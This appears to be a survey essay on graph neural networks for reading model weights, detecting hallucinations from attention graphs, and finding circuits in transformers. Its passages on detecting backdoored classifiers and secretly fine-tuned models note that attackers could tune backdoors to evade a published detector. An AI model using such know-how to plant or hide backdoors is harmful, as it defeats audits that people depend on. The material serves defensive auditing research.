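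*Neural Networks Are Graphs!* (Zhang, Kofinas and Zhang, 2023) presented a similar design at about the same time, and *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. One test in the 2024 paper used small networks that each store a single image by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its colour. Given such a network's weights, the GNN had to identify the handwritten digit in the image. It was right 91.4% of the time, but only 83.9% without the position labels on input and output nodes. The 2023 version had reached 97% using "probe features", which come from running the target network on a few learned inputs, so it did not work from the weights alone.

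Kofinas and colleagues also compared their metanetworks with StatNN, an older method that summarises each layer by simple statistics such as the mean and spread of its weights. For predicting the accuracy of classifiers that shared one design, the best graph-based version had a rank correlation of 0.935, compared with 0.915 for StatNN. When the classifiers varied in design, the scores were 0.817 and 0.719. They also trained a GNN to update another network's weights during training. Image classifiers trained this way for 1,000 steps, on a task the GNN had not been trained on, were 64% accurate, compared with 55% for those trained with the standard method, Adam.

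### Weights that can be rescaled

Like swapping neurons, rescaling a neuron's weights can leave the network's function unchanged. In the example, we can double the first neuron's incoming weight from 2 to 4 and halve its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5. The output is still 11, but the edge weights are different, so the first graph metanetworks treated this as a different network. With ReLU, this rescaling works for any positive factor, but with tanh and sine, two other common activation functions, only a change of sign works.

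*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) introduced a GNN that takes such rescaling into account. For ReLU, one way to do this is to divide a neuron's list of numbers by its Euclidean length, so that (2, 4) and (20, 40) both become (0.45, 0.89). On networks that store pictures of clothes, this GNN identified the item 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the GNN of Kofinas and colleagues and 74.8% for their best version with probe features. It had almost no advantage in predicting classifiers' accuracy. On one set of ReLU classifiers, its rank correlation was 0.928, compared with 0.927 for the best earlier method.

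A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary metanetwork on randomly rescaled copies of each network. This helped with sign changes, since each neuron has only two versions. It made predictions worse with ReLU, because the scaling factors have no upper limit and no training set can cover them all. The 2024 design didn't handle the normalisation layers and skip connections that transformers rely on, so it couldn't be used on language models.

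### The symmetries of attention

In October 2026, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues worked out the symmetries of a complete language model in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*. The most difficult ones are in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much information each word takes from other words. A head scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's features by query weights and the other word's features by key weights, then taking the product of the two results.

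Suppose each word has a single feature, with a value of 1 for the first word and 4 for the second. With a query weight of 3 and a key weight of 2, the first word's query is 3, the second word's key is 8 and the score is 24. With weights of 6 and 1, the query is 6, the key is 4 and the score is again 24. The score depends only on the product of the two weights, so infinitely many pairs of weights give the same score.

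In a real head the weights form two matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix $G$ and adjusting the other to compensate changes nothing:

$$(W_q G)(W_k G^{-\top})^{\top} = W_q\, G\, G^{-1} W_k^{\top} = W_q W_k^{\top}$$

In the example with single numbers, $G$ is 2. Changes of this kind form a much larger family than swapping or rescaling neurons. For instance, if queries and keys have two numbers each, rotating all of them by the same angle leaves every score the same. The value and output weights, which determine what information a head passes on, can be changed in the same way without affecting the head's output.

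Wolanowsky and colleagues call their method GMT. Its exact variant puts the entries of the products on the edges instead of the original weights, so the pairs (3, 2) and (6, 1) both become an edge with the value 6.

The graph must also prevent exchanges that would change the function. A transformer keeps a running list of features for each word, and every layer adds to it. The list can be in any order, but the order must be the same at every layer. GMT enforces this with coupling edges, which have no weight and join each position in one layer to the same position in the next. Coupling edges also link the table that turns words into features at the start of the model to the table that turns features back into words at the end, because each word must keep the same place in both.

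Heads can also be swapped, but only as wholes. Swapping only the first node of head A with the first node of head B would produce two heads that the model doesn't contain. To prevent this, GMT adds one head node per head and connects it to all of that head's nodes. The graphs of Lim and colleagues and of Kofinas and colleagues used one set of nodes for all the heads in a layer, so they didn't rule out such swaps.

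### When two graphs match

Two graphs match, or are isomorphic, if renumbering the nodes of one produces the other. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that

$$\Gamma(w) \cong \Gamma(w') \iff w' \in \mathcal{G}\cdot w$$

Here $\Gamma(w)$ is the graph of a model with weights $w$, $\cong$ means "matches", and $\mathcal{G}\cdot w$ is the set of all weights that the listed symmetries can produce from $w$. The right-to-left direction of the theorem guarantees that a GNN gives the same answer for all weights in that set, and the left-to-right direction guarantees that the graph loses only the information about which of those weights the model has.

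For the exact variant, the second guarantee requires the heads' matrices to have full rank, or to be nonzero if they are single numbers. For example, the pairs (0, 2) and (2, 0) both have a product of 0, but no factor turns one into the other. This exception seems harmless, because every score is 0 for a head with either pair.

The theorem concerns the graphs themselves, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular GNN can distinguish two graphs that don't match. GMT also ignores some rescaling symmetries that normalisation layers allow, so two models can compute the same function and still have different graphs.

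The exact variant takes a lot of computation. In a model with 4,096 features per word and heads of size 128, the query and key matrices of one head have about 1 million weights in total, but their product has 16.8 million entries. The other variant takes less computation because it keeps the original weights, with one edge for each. It accounts for the reordering of a head's dimensions but treats (3, 2) and (6, 1) as different heads. Since every edge is a single weight, it can also make predictions about individual weights, which the exact variant can't.

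### Three tests on small language models

In the first test, the metanetworks predicted the mix of text a language model was trained on. Wolanowsky and colleagues trained 3,000 models on different mixtures of Shakespeare, simple children's stories and Wikipedia. The models had 91,000 to 150,000 weights and predicted text one character at a time. The table shows the error in the predicted shares as a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction, and in percentage points. The first row shows the average error expected from guessing one third for each source, given how they drew the mixtures.

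| | KL divergence | Average error per share |
|---|---|---|
| Always one third each | 0.265 | 19.8 points |
| List of weights | 0.264 | 19.5 points |
| Earlier graph metanetwork | 0.170 | 14.4 points |
| GMT, cheaper variant | 0.124 | 12.1 points |
| GMT, exact variant | 0.124 | 11.9 points |

The list-based metanetwork had learned almost nothing. GMT reduced the earlier graph metanetwork's divergence by about a quarter (Wolanowsky and colleagues report 25%, but the table's figures give 27%). GMT's estimates were still off by 12 points per share, so it might estimate a model's share of Shakespeare at 60% when the true share is 72%.

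The exact variant did no better than the one that needs less compute, so the symmetry between (3, 2) and (6, 1), which takes up much of the theory, made no measurable difference here. Part of GMT's lead comes from having more information, because the earlier graph left out the table that turns characters into features. GMT still had a clear lead when the researchers removed both character tables from every graph, which suggests that its treatment of heads and layers helps too.

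The other two tests used 4,000 larger models, each with 3.8 to 5.1 million weights, all trained on Shakespeare. Half were then fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which changed a random selection of each model's weight matrices. One test was to detect which models had been fine-tuned, and the other was to locate the changed weights.

| Accuracy | Was the model fine-tuned? | Which weights changed? |
|---|---|---|
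| List of weights | 50.0% | 75.9% |
| Earlier graph metanetwork | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| GMT, cheaper variant | 84.8% | 95.2% |
| GMT, exact variant | 86.1% | not applicable |

The list again did no better than guessing, since calling every weight unchanged scores 75.9%. GMT cut the earlier graph metanetwork's error in locating changes from 9.6% to 4.8%, but was only slightly better at detecting fine-tuned models.

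Locating changed weights is also easier than it sounds. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, adds a simple pattern to a whole matrix at once, so practically every weight in a matrix changes or none does. The task is therefore to identify which of a model's 24 adaptable matrices changed. A basic statistical check of each matrix might find many of these patterns, but the comparison didn't include one. Anyone who has the original model can find the changes exactly by subtracting one set of weights from the other, so a metanetwork is only needed when the original is missing.

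### Pooling neurons into heads and layers

Language models in use have billions of weights, and a GNN with one edge per weight soon runs out of memory. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) addresses this by doing most of the message passing on a much smaller graph. The metanetwork runs one round on the full graph, then pools the neurons of each head or layer into one node, using statistics such as the mean, maximum and spread of their representations. The remaining rounds run on this smaller graph.

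For an image transformer with about 21 million weights, the full graph has 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges. A graph with one node per attention head has 208 nodes and 363 edges, and a graph with one node per layer has 88 nodes and 123 edges. All three graphs are 27 steps across, so message passing takes as many rounds to cross the small graphs as the full one, but each round takes far less computation and memory. On the full graph, a second round exceeded the memory of a 64-gigabyte processor.

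If the target has $L$ layers of $d$ neurons, a flat metanetwork with $K$ rounds and $w$ numbers per node needs memory in proportion to $Ld^2Kw$. With pooling, the requirement becomes

$$L d^2 (k_1 + 1)\, w_1 + L k_2 w_2$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of rounds before and after pooling, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the corresponding widths. The large factor $d^2$ multiplies only the first term, so extra rounds after pooling cost almost nothing. With a cheaper kind of first round, a training step on the 21-million-weight transformer took 13.2 gigabytes, compared with 51.8 for a flat metanetwork with a single round. This was the only version that could process a transformer with 86 million weights on one processor.

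The next table gives rank correlations for predicting accuracy. The last column shows the best of two to four hierarchical versions, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

| Target networks | StatNN | Flat graph metanetwork | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (11 million weights), a tenth of the training data | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.860 |
| ResNet-18, all the training data | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
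| Image transformers, 21 million weights | 0.877 | 0.804 | 0.940 |
| Image transformers, 2 to 48 million weights | 0.795 | 0.577 | 0.863 |

With enough data on a medium-sized network, pooling saves memory without changing accuracy. On the larger transformers, the flat metanetwork does worse than StatNN, which uses simple statistics, so a detailed graph helps little when memory allows only one round of message passing.

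The most practical test was detecting backdoors. An attacker who tampers with an image classifier's training data can make it give a chosen answer whenever a picture contains a hidden trigger and behave normally otherwise. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 classifiers with each of three such attacks and measured how well metanetworks could distinguish them from clean ones.

| AUROC | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
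|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical, with a graph transformer after pooling | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The last version was almost perfect, but StatNN, which uses no message passing, was nearly as good. The flat metanetwork performed at about chance on two of the attacks. These attacks evidently leave traces in the overall statistics of the weights, which a detector can pick up without representing how the backdoor works.

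### Labels without mechanisms

Someone auditing a classifier downloaded from an unknown source may only need to know whether to trust it, and "probably backdoored" is reason enough to choose another. Metanetworks need neither the trigger nor the classifier's training data, and once trained they can check thousands of models quickly. Wolanowsky and colleagues describe their tasks as "small-scale proxies" for such audits, which is fair, since their largest model has 5 million weights.

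A detector's label can be unreliable even as an alarm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models on a website have been secretly fine-tuned, and that a detector correctly classifies 86% of the altered models and 86% of the untouched ones. It flags 86 altered models and 126 untouched ones, so most of its alarms are false. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also warn that a clean result doesn't guarantee a safe model and that attackers could use a published detector to design backdoors that evade it.

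A label also falls short as an explanation because it doesn't describe how a network produces its output. "Backdoored" doesn't identify the trigger, the answer it produces or the weights that connect the two. "72% Shakespeare" describes a model's training but not how the model chooses its next character. GMT made its estimates without information about which character was which, because its graph deliberately treats the vocabulary as unordered. A predicted accuracy explains even less about the mechanism, since two classifiers can both score 80% and make entirely different mistakes.

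Lim and colleagues provide the best theoretical reply to this objection. They prove that a suitable graph metanetwork can reproduce the whole computation of its input network, so it can compute the information needed for an explanation. But the proof shows only that suitable weights for the metanetwork exist. Training optimizes the metanetwork to predict the right label, and if a simple statistic is enough for that, training doesn't favour weights that capture the input network's mechanism.

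One could also apply an explainer such as GNNExplainer to the metanetwork to find which edges led it to label a classifier "backdoored". Those edges are weights of the classifier, but they explain the metanetwork's output. They are evidence about the classifier itself only if a test shows that changing them disables the trigger and leaves the classifier's other behaviour intact.

The same applies to GMT's map of changed weights, which comes closer to an explanation than any other output in these studies. We can know that fine-tuning altered a matrix without knowing what the alteration does. If restoring that matrix to its original weights removed the model's new skill at imitating Wikipedia, and restoring others didn't, the map would point to part of a mechanism. Wolanowsky and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

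A metanetwork can also improve a network without explaining it. In one of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' tests, a hierarchical metanetwork adjusted the remaining weights of ResNet-18 classifiers after 80% of their weights had been removed. Ordinary fine-tuning needed about 200 steps to match this single edit. But the edit only produces new weights, which are no easier for people to interpret than the old ones.

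### Outputs that describe a mechanism

An output counts as an explanation if people can use it to predict what the network will do with a new input, which is the stricter test proposed for written explanations. A short program that computes the same function as the network would pass.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) reported an example of reading weights with language models instead of GNNs. Two AI agents received the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout and translated them into Python code without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, their average score was 502.9, the same as the network's.

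However, this network was unusually easy to read. OpenAI's Astra had written its weights directly, setting only 4% of them, to values as large as 1,000, so that the neurons that make its decisions are always fully on or fully off. A normally trained Breakout network had nearly all its weights set, with a typical size of 0.08. The result shows that weights can be enough for a full explanation, but not that anyone can yet extract one from an ordinary trained network.

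In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, had to diagnose a medical network from its weights and return the smallest set of changes that would make it follow the clinical protocol, or none if it already did. This output is more informative than a label because it identifies a specific fault and specific weights, so a hospital can apply the changes and test whether the fault is gone.

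*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) calls analyzing a network's weights "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". Most research on the internals of language models observes the computation, using graphs of either a model's signals on one input or its larger components.

GNNs could in principle learn to produce programs too, if researchers had enough networks with known mechanisms to train them on. *Tracr* (2023) supplies such networks by converting known programs into transformer weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trained another transformer to reverse the conversion, and it recovered programs with useful accuracy. But Tracr's weights look very different from trained weights, so the method may not work on trained networks. The recovered programs were also hard to read. They had only 5 to 12 lines, but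 a person could still need several minutes to work out what one did.

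## Reading a language model's internal signals, 2025 to 2026

To detect that a particular answer from a language model is wrong, a metanetwork needs signals from the run that produced it, because the model's weights are the same for every question. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) turns these signals into a graph and trains a GNN called CHARM to find hallucinations, which are statements that the facts or the model's source material don't support. Like most metanetworks, CHARM predicts a property without explaining it.

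*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of a hallucination. Two language models had to describe a restaurant from a record that showed it closed on Mondays, and both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday.

### From one answer to a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token becomes a node. Attention measures what share of a token's information comes from each earlier token and from the token itself. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer.

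An edge joins two tokens if the later one attends to the earlier one. The edge carries one number per attention head, which is the share of the later token's attention that goes to the earlier token in that head. Llama-2-7B, one of the models tested, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each edge carries 1,024 numbers. A node's features are the 1,024 shares of attention that the token gives to itself. Frasca and colleagues can also add the token's activations from one or more layers.

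Every token gives every earlier token at least a little attention, so the full graph has an edge between every pair. CHARM therefore sets each attention share of 0.05 or less to zero and deletes an edge if all its shares are zero. If one head has a share of 0.30 and the other 1,023 heads have 0.01, the edge stays, with one nonzero value. CHARM also leaves out edges between prompt tokens. On one set of questions about documents, this produced about 15,000 edges per graph. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 raised that to 198,000 and used 11 times as much memory, without improving detection.

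### How CHARM scores a token

The GNN then runs one to three rounds of message passing:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = U\Big(h_i,\; \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j} M(h_j,\, a_{ij},\, p_{ij})\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation of token $i$, and the sum covers the $d_i$ earlier tokens that share an edge with it. The list $a_{ij}$ holds the attention shares kept after thresholding, and $p_{ij}$ marks whether token $j$ belongs to the prompt or to the response. $M$ and $U$ are small trainable networks, as in the general formula for message passing.

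After the last round, another small network converts each response token's representation into a probability that the token is part of a hallucination. CHARM scores a whole response by first averaging the representations of the response's tokens. Messages travel only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's score doesn't depend on anything the model generates after it.

### Reproducing the Lookback Lens

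The Lookback Lens, a simpler detector from 2024, compares how much attention a token gives to the prompt and to the response so far. For each head it computes

$$\ell = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the average share per prompt token and $R$ is the average share per response token. Suppose the prompt has four tokens and the model has written four more. In one head, the latest token gives 0.20 to each prompt token and 0.05 to each response token, including itself. Then $\ell$ is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. If the shares were the other way round, $\ell$ would be 0.20. A low value is a warning sign, because the model is relying on its own text more than on its source. The Lookback Lens feeds the values from all the heads into a logistic regression, which weights them and converts the total into a probability.

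Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of message passing can compute $\ell$ to any desired accuracy. $M$ uses the mark $p_{ij}$ to put attention to the prompt in one slot and attention to the response in another. In the example, the messages add up to 0.80 from the four prompt tokens and 0.15 from the three earlier response tokens. $U$ adds the token's attention to itself, 0.05, to the response total, divides both totals by four and computes the ratio. A similar proof covers LLM-Check, a detector based on tokens' attention to themselves.

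The proof assumes that the text has a limited length and that CHARM adds up the messages from all earlier tokens. But in the experiments, CHARM averaged the messages and discarded weak attention. As with graph metanetworks, a trained CHARM may compute something quite different from what the proof describes.

### CHARM against simpler detectors

Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on five datasets. On NQ (questions about a supplied document) and CNN (news summaries), the task was to find the hallucinated tokens in text from Llama-2-7B-chat. On the other three, the task was to judge whole responses from Mistral-7B-instruct. The table gives AUROC for CHARM and for the best of three activation probes, each a logistic regression on one layer's activations.

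| Dataset | Best activation probe | Best earlier attention method | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.730 | 0.719 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| CNN | 0.713 | 0.744 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Movies (facts about films) | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Winobias (gender bias) | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Math | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

A version of CHARM came first on every dataset, but which version did best varied. The attention-only version lost to an activation probe on Winobias and Math, and the version with activations added lost to one on NQ and CNN. A user needs labelled examples to find out which version works better on their data.

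CHARM's margins over simple methods were often small. On CNN, it led the Lookback Lens by 0.01, though the lead was clearer on a second measure that gives more weight to finding the rare hallucinated tokens. On Movies, averaging each token's self-attention with that of its neighbours and applying a logistic regression scored 0.786. CHARM compared more favourably with methods that query the language model repeatedly. One of these, semantic entropy, generates ten extra answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning. It scored 0.70 on Movies and took about six seconds per answer, whereas CHARM took a fraction of a millisecond.

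To test whether the graph helped, Frasca and colleagues trained a version of CHARM without edges. AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on CNN and from 0.817 to 0.806 on Math, where they used the activations of a later layer. The edges also carry the attention between tokens, so deleting them removes data as well as message passing. On CNN, the Lookback Lens, which uses that attention without a GNN, did much better than CHARM without edges, so most of the drop there probably comes from the missing attention data.

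### New datasets and new language models

CHARM's scores dropped by about 0.1 when it was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Trained on NQ and tested on CNN, it scored 0.641, behind the Lookback Lens at 0.686. Trained on CNN and tested on NQ, it scored 0.655, ahead of the Lookback Lens at 0.620.

Performance fell far more when the language model changed. Bar-Shalom and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CHARM, trained detectors on five language models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. CHARM's average AUROC was 0.481, no better than guessing, because heads in the same position have different functions in different models. For the word "Sunday" in the restaurant example, the Lookback measure of head 13 in layer 30 was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and almost zero in Mistral-7B. Across all 1,024 head positions, the correlation between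 the two models was 0.04.

Their own GNN, LEMON, treats the heads within a layer as interchangeable, so its score can't depend on how the heads are numbered. Graph metanetworks handle the order of neurons in much the same way. LEMON also uses the probability that the language model gave to each token it generated.

| Detector | Average AUROC on an unseen language model |
|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.481 |
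| Activation probe | 0.514 |
| Token probabilities alone | 0.598 |
| LEMON with heads in fixed positions | 0.587 |
| LEMON without the attention graph | 0.645 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Making the heads interchangeable improved the score by about 0.1, twice as much as including the attention graph did. LEMON also transferred to ten other language models and two new datasets. It averaged 0.677 there, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities, although each test had at most 100 examples.

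LEMON can run while the language model is writing and stop it partway through an answer. On Llama-2-13B this added 6 to 8% to the running time. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that the hallucination rate in the text users would receive, averaged over strict and lenient stopping rules, was 8.9% with LEMON and 12.3% with token probabilities. In another test, LEMON used only the prompt to predict whether an attack on the model's safety training would succeed. It scored 0.650, compared with 0.585 for the best simpler method.

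### Graphs of learned features

An attention graph shows which tokens a model drew on, but not what information it took from them. An attribution graph is more detailed. Its nodes are learned features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as "Texas" or "multiplication". Its edges are estimates of how much one feature influenced another.

The features usually come from transcoders, which are networks each trained to imitate one of the model's MLP layers (the parts that process each token separately) while using only a few of their many features at a time. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders with 131,072 features per layer, of which at most 128 were active for any token.

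In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the edge from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ as

$$w_{ij} = a_i\; v_j^{\top} J_{ij}\, v_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is the direction in which the feature changes the token's representation, and $v_j$ is the direction to which feature $j$ responds. The matrix $J_{ij}$ describes how the layers in between transmit the change. If $a_i$ is 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the input of $j$, the edge weight is 0.6.

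This calculation treats the model as linear around one input and holds its attention fixed, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes. An attribution graph can trace the path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but because attention is fixed, it can't show why the model attended to "Dallas". Error nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

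### Finding mistakes in reasoning and code

Zhao and colleagues built an attribution graph for every step of a language model's written reasoning and trained a classifier to find the incorrect steps. The classifier uses gradient-boosted decision trees rather than a GNN. These trees combine many small sets of yes-or-no rules, and their input is a fixed list of statistics about each graph, such as the number of active features, their average influence and the density of the graph.

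The classifier had an AUROC of 0.925 on arithmetic, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative. Removing the statistics about connections lowered the score the least, to 0.909, while removing those about the features' activations and influence lowered it to 0.883. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.570 on word problems.

CodeCircuit applies the same approach to computer code, using one graph per line and the same kind of classifier. He et al. had Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, write programs in three languages and had GPT-4o judge each line.

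| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | 0.514 | 0.575 | 0.591 |
| CodeCircuit | 0.799 | 0.681 | 0.722 |
| CodeCircuit, trained on another language | 0.532 to 0.554 | 0.587 to 0.622 | 0.571 to 0.593 |

He and colleagues describe the last row as robust generalisation, but most of these scores are only slightly better than guessing. The comparison in the first two rows is also uneven, because CodeCircuit was trained on GPT-4o's labels, while the alternatives were general measures of confidence or consistency, not classifiers trained on those labels. An activation probe would have been a fairer comparison. GPT-4o also supplied the test labels, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which can misjudge a line of code.

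The best evidence that these graphs reflect the model's computation comes from corrections of individual errors. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7. The graph contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147. A similar intervention by He and colleagues repaired a faulty search program. These are selected cases, and neither paper gives a success rate.

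### Describing the graph in words

An attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes, and a researcher may need one to two hours to sort them into meaningful groups. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this work without a GNN. Its experiments used the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, not transcoder features.

ADAG gives each neuron two profiles, one for how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and one for how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely next token. To compare two neurons, it computes the cosine similarity for each profile, replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a combined similarity of 0.72. If the neurons have opposed effects on the output, their combined similarity is 0, however similar their inputs are. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts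 the neurons into the number of groups the user has chosen.

One language model writes candidate descriptions of each group. Another tries to predict the group's profile from a description and the prompts alone. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, ADAG found a group it labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching off those neurons cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

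Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt in which a hurried user has five pills left over. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes recommended taking them all, and it gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers.

| Group of neurons | Harmful advice, group switched off | Harmful advice, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |

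The first group behaves as its label suggests. Switching off the third group made harmful advice less common, even though the group is labeled as deflecting unsafe requests. The label does fit the correlation across variants of the prompt, where harmful advice was less common when the group contributed more. An overseer who relied on the label alone would have predicted the wrong effect from switching the group off, so these descriptions need testing by intervention.

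In August 2026, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) introduced an even simpler method. It gave GPT-5 mini a written description of each feature and asked it to form the groups, ignoring the edges. The method found the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. A small graph cost about five cents. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about how the model does the calculation.

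### When a GNN is worth using

A GNN can learn which combinations of nodes and edges matter, so it is most useful when there are many labelled graphs and nobody knows the relevant pattern in advance. CHARM has many training examples because every labelled response token counts as one, but the pattern is already partly known, since the Lookback Lens captures much of it on CNN. Other detectors treat attention as a graph but don't train a GNN. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) analyses distances between prompt and response tokens, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a score for tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

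CodeCircuit is a more promising place to try a GNN. Its statistics leave out which concepts the features stand for, so a graph that runs through "multiplication" can have the same statistics as one that runs through "addition". A GNN could distinguish them if each node included information about its feature. Zhao and colleagues found that connections matter least, which is a reason to doubt that a GNN would help, but they tested only summary statistics of the connections, which may miss the patterns a GNN would find. The main comparison in *CodeCircuit* doesn't include a GNN.

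There is almost no data for training a GNN to do ADAG's task. Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated, which is far too few for supervised training. The output also has to be in words, which a GNN doesn't produce.

### What a warning leaves unexplained

A high score on the word "Sunday" shows an overseer where to check, in time to stop the answer. It doesn't show the correct opening hours, or whether the model overlooked the record, misinterpreted it or followed a common phrase.

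As with detectors of altered models, most warnings can be false. In Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic data, 1.2% of the steps were wrong. With the threshold set to catch 95% of those errors, their classifier also flagged 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would give nearly 3,800 warnings, of which only 114 would be real errors. Such a score is useful for choosing which answers get a second, more intensive check, but it isn't enough by itself to justify rejecting an answer.

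No published study appears to have applied a GNN explainer to CHARM, LEMON or a similar detector. Bar-Shalom and colleagues leave using LEMON to find important heads for future work. GNNExplainer could search for the attention edges that led the detector to give a warning, but with one mask value per edge it wouldn't show which of the 1,024 heads mattered. As with metanetworks, the result would explain only the detector, unless blocking the same attention in the language model also changed the text that model wrote.

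## Finding circuits in transformers, 2026

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation graph that suffices to reproduce a given behaviour, and the search for one is called circuit localization. The basic step in research on circuits is to block a signal inside a language model and measure how the output changes. Tan and colleagues trained a GNN to recognise circuits in transformers and, in a separate experiment, adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining GNNs, to find circuits in the same transformers.

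### A transformer as a graph of components

A transformer's main components are its attention heads and MLP blocks. Each takes its input from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token, and adds its output back to the stream. A component's input is therefore the sum of all earlier components' outputs. In the computation graph, the components are nodes, and an edge connects each one to every later one. The message on an edge is the earlier component's contribution to the later component's input. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, this graph has about 32,500 edges.

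Researchers test an edge with two prompts, one clean and one corrupted. In indirect object identification (IOI), the most widely used task in the field, a clean prompt might be "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, so it has no right answer. To remove an edge, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but replace that edge's message with the one it carries on the corrupted prompt, as *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes. A set of edges counts as a circuit if the model still answers "Mary" when all the other edges carry corrupted messages.

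Most methods start from scratch for each model and task. ACDC tests edges by removing them one at a time, and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every removal at once by multiplying the change in each edge's message by a gradient. EAP-IG refines this by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask by gradient descent, much as GNNExplainer does for a GNN.

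### Edges that matter together

Tan and colleagues measure the interaction $I$ between two edges by how far the damage from removing both departs from the total for removing each alone:

$$I = \delta_{12} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2)$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the increases in the model's error when only the first or only the second edge carries a corrupted message, and $\delta_{12}$ is the increase when both do. Suppose two edges carry the same information, so that removing either one raises the error by only 0.1 but removing both raises it by 0.9. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, and a method that scores edges separately might discard both. For the two bonds of the earlier nitro group, the interaction is negative, 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.6, because losing one bond already causes most of the increase in error. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls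 the first kind of combination an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and it calls edges whose effects simply add up ADDER gates. It found that methods based on trained masks recover far more ADDER edges than OR or AND edges.

For two edges that enter the same component, Tan and colleagues show where the interaction comes from. If the changes in the messages, $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$, are small, then

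$$I \approx \Delta m_1^{\top}\, Q\, \Delta m_2$$

where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the error with respect to the component's input. For example, let the input be a single number, 1, and let the error be its square, so that $Q$ is 2. If the edges change the input by 0.1 and 0.3, the interaction is 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The exact calculation, 1.4² − 1.1² − 1.3² + 1², gives the same result. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it leaves this term out.

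At a given token, $Q$ is the same for every pair of edges entering the component, and only the messages differ. Tan and colleagues take this as a reason to use a GNN, which can apply one learned rule wherever edges meet. But the formula assumes a smooth error function, and changing the names in a prompt may not be a small change.

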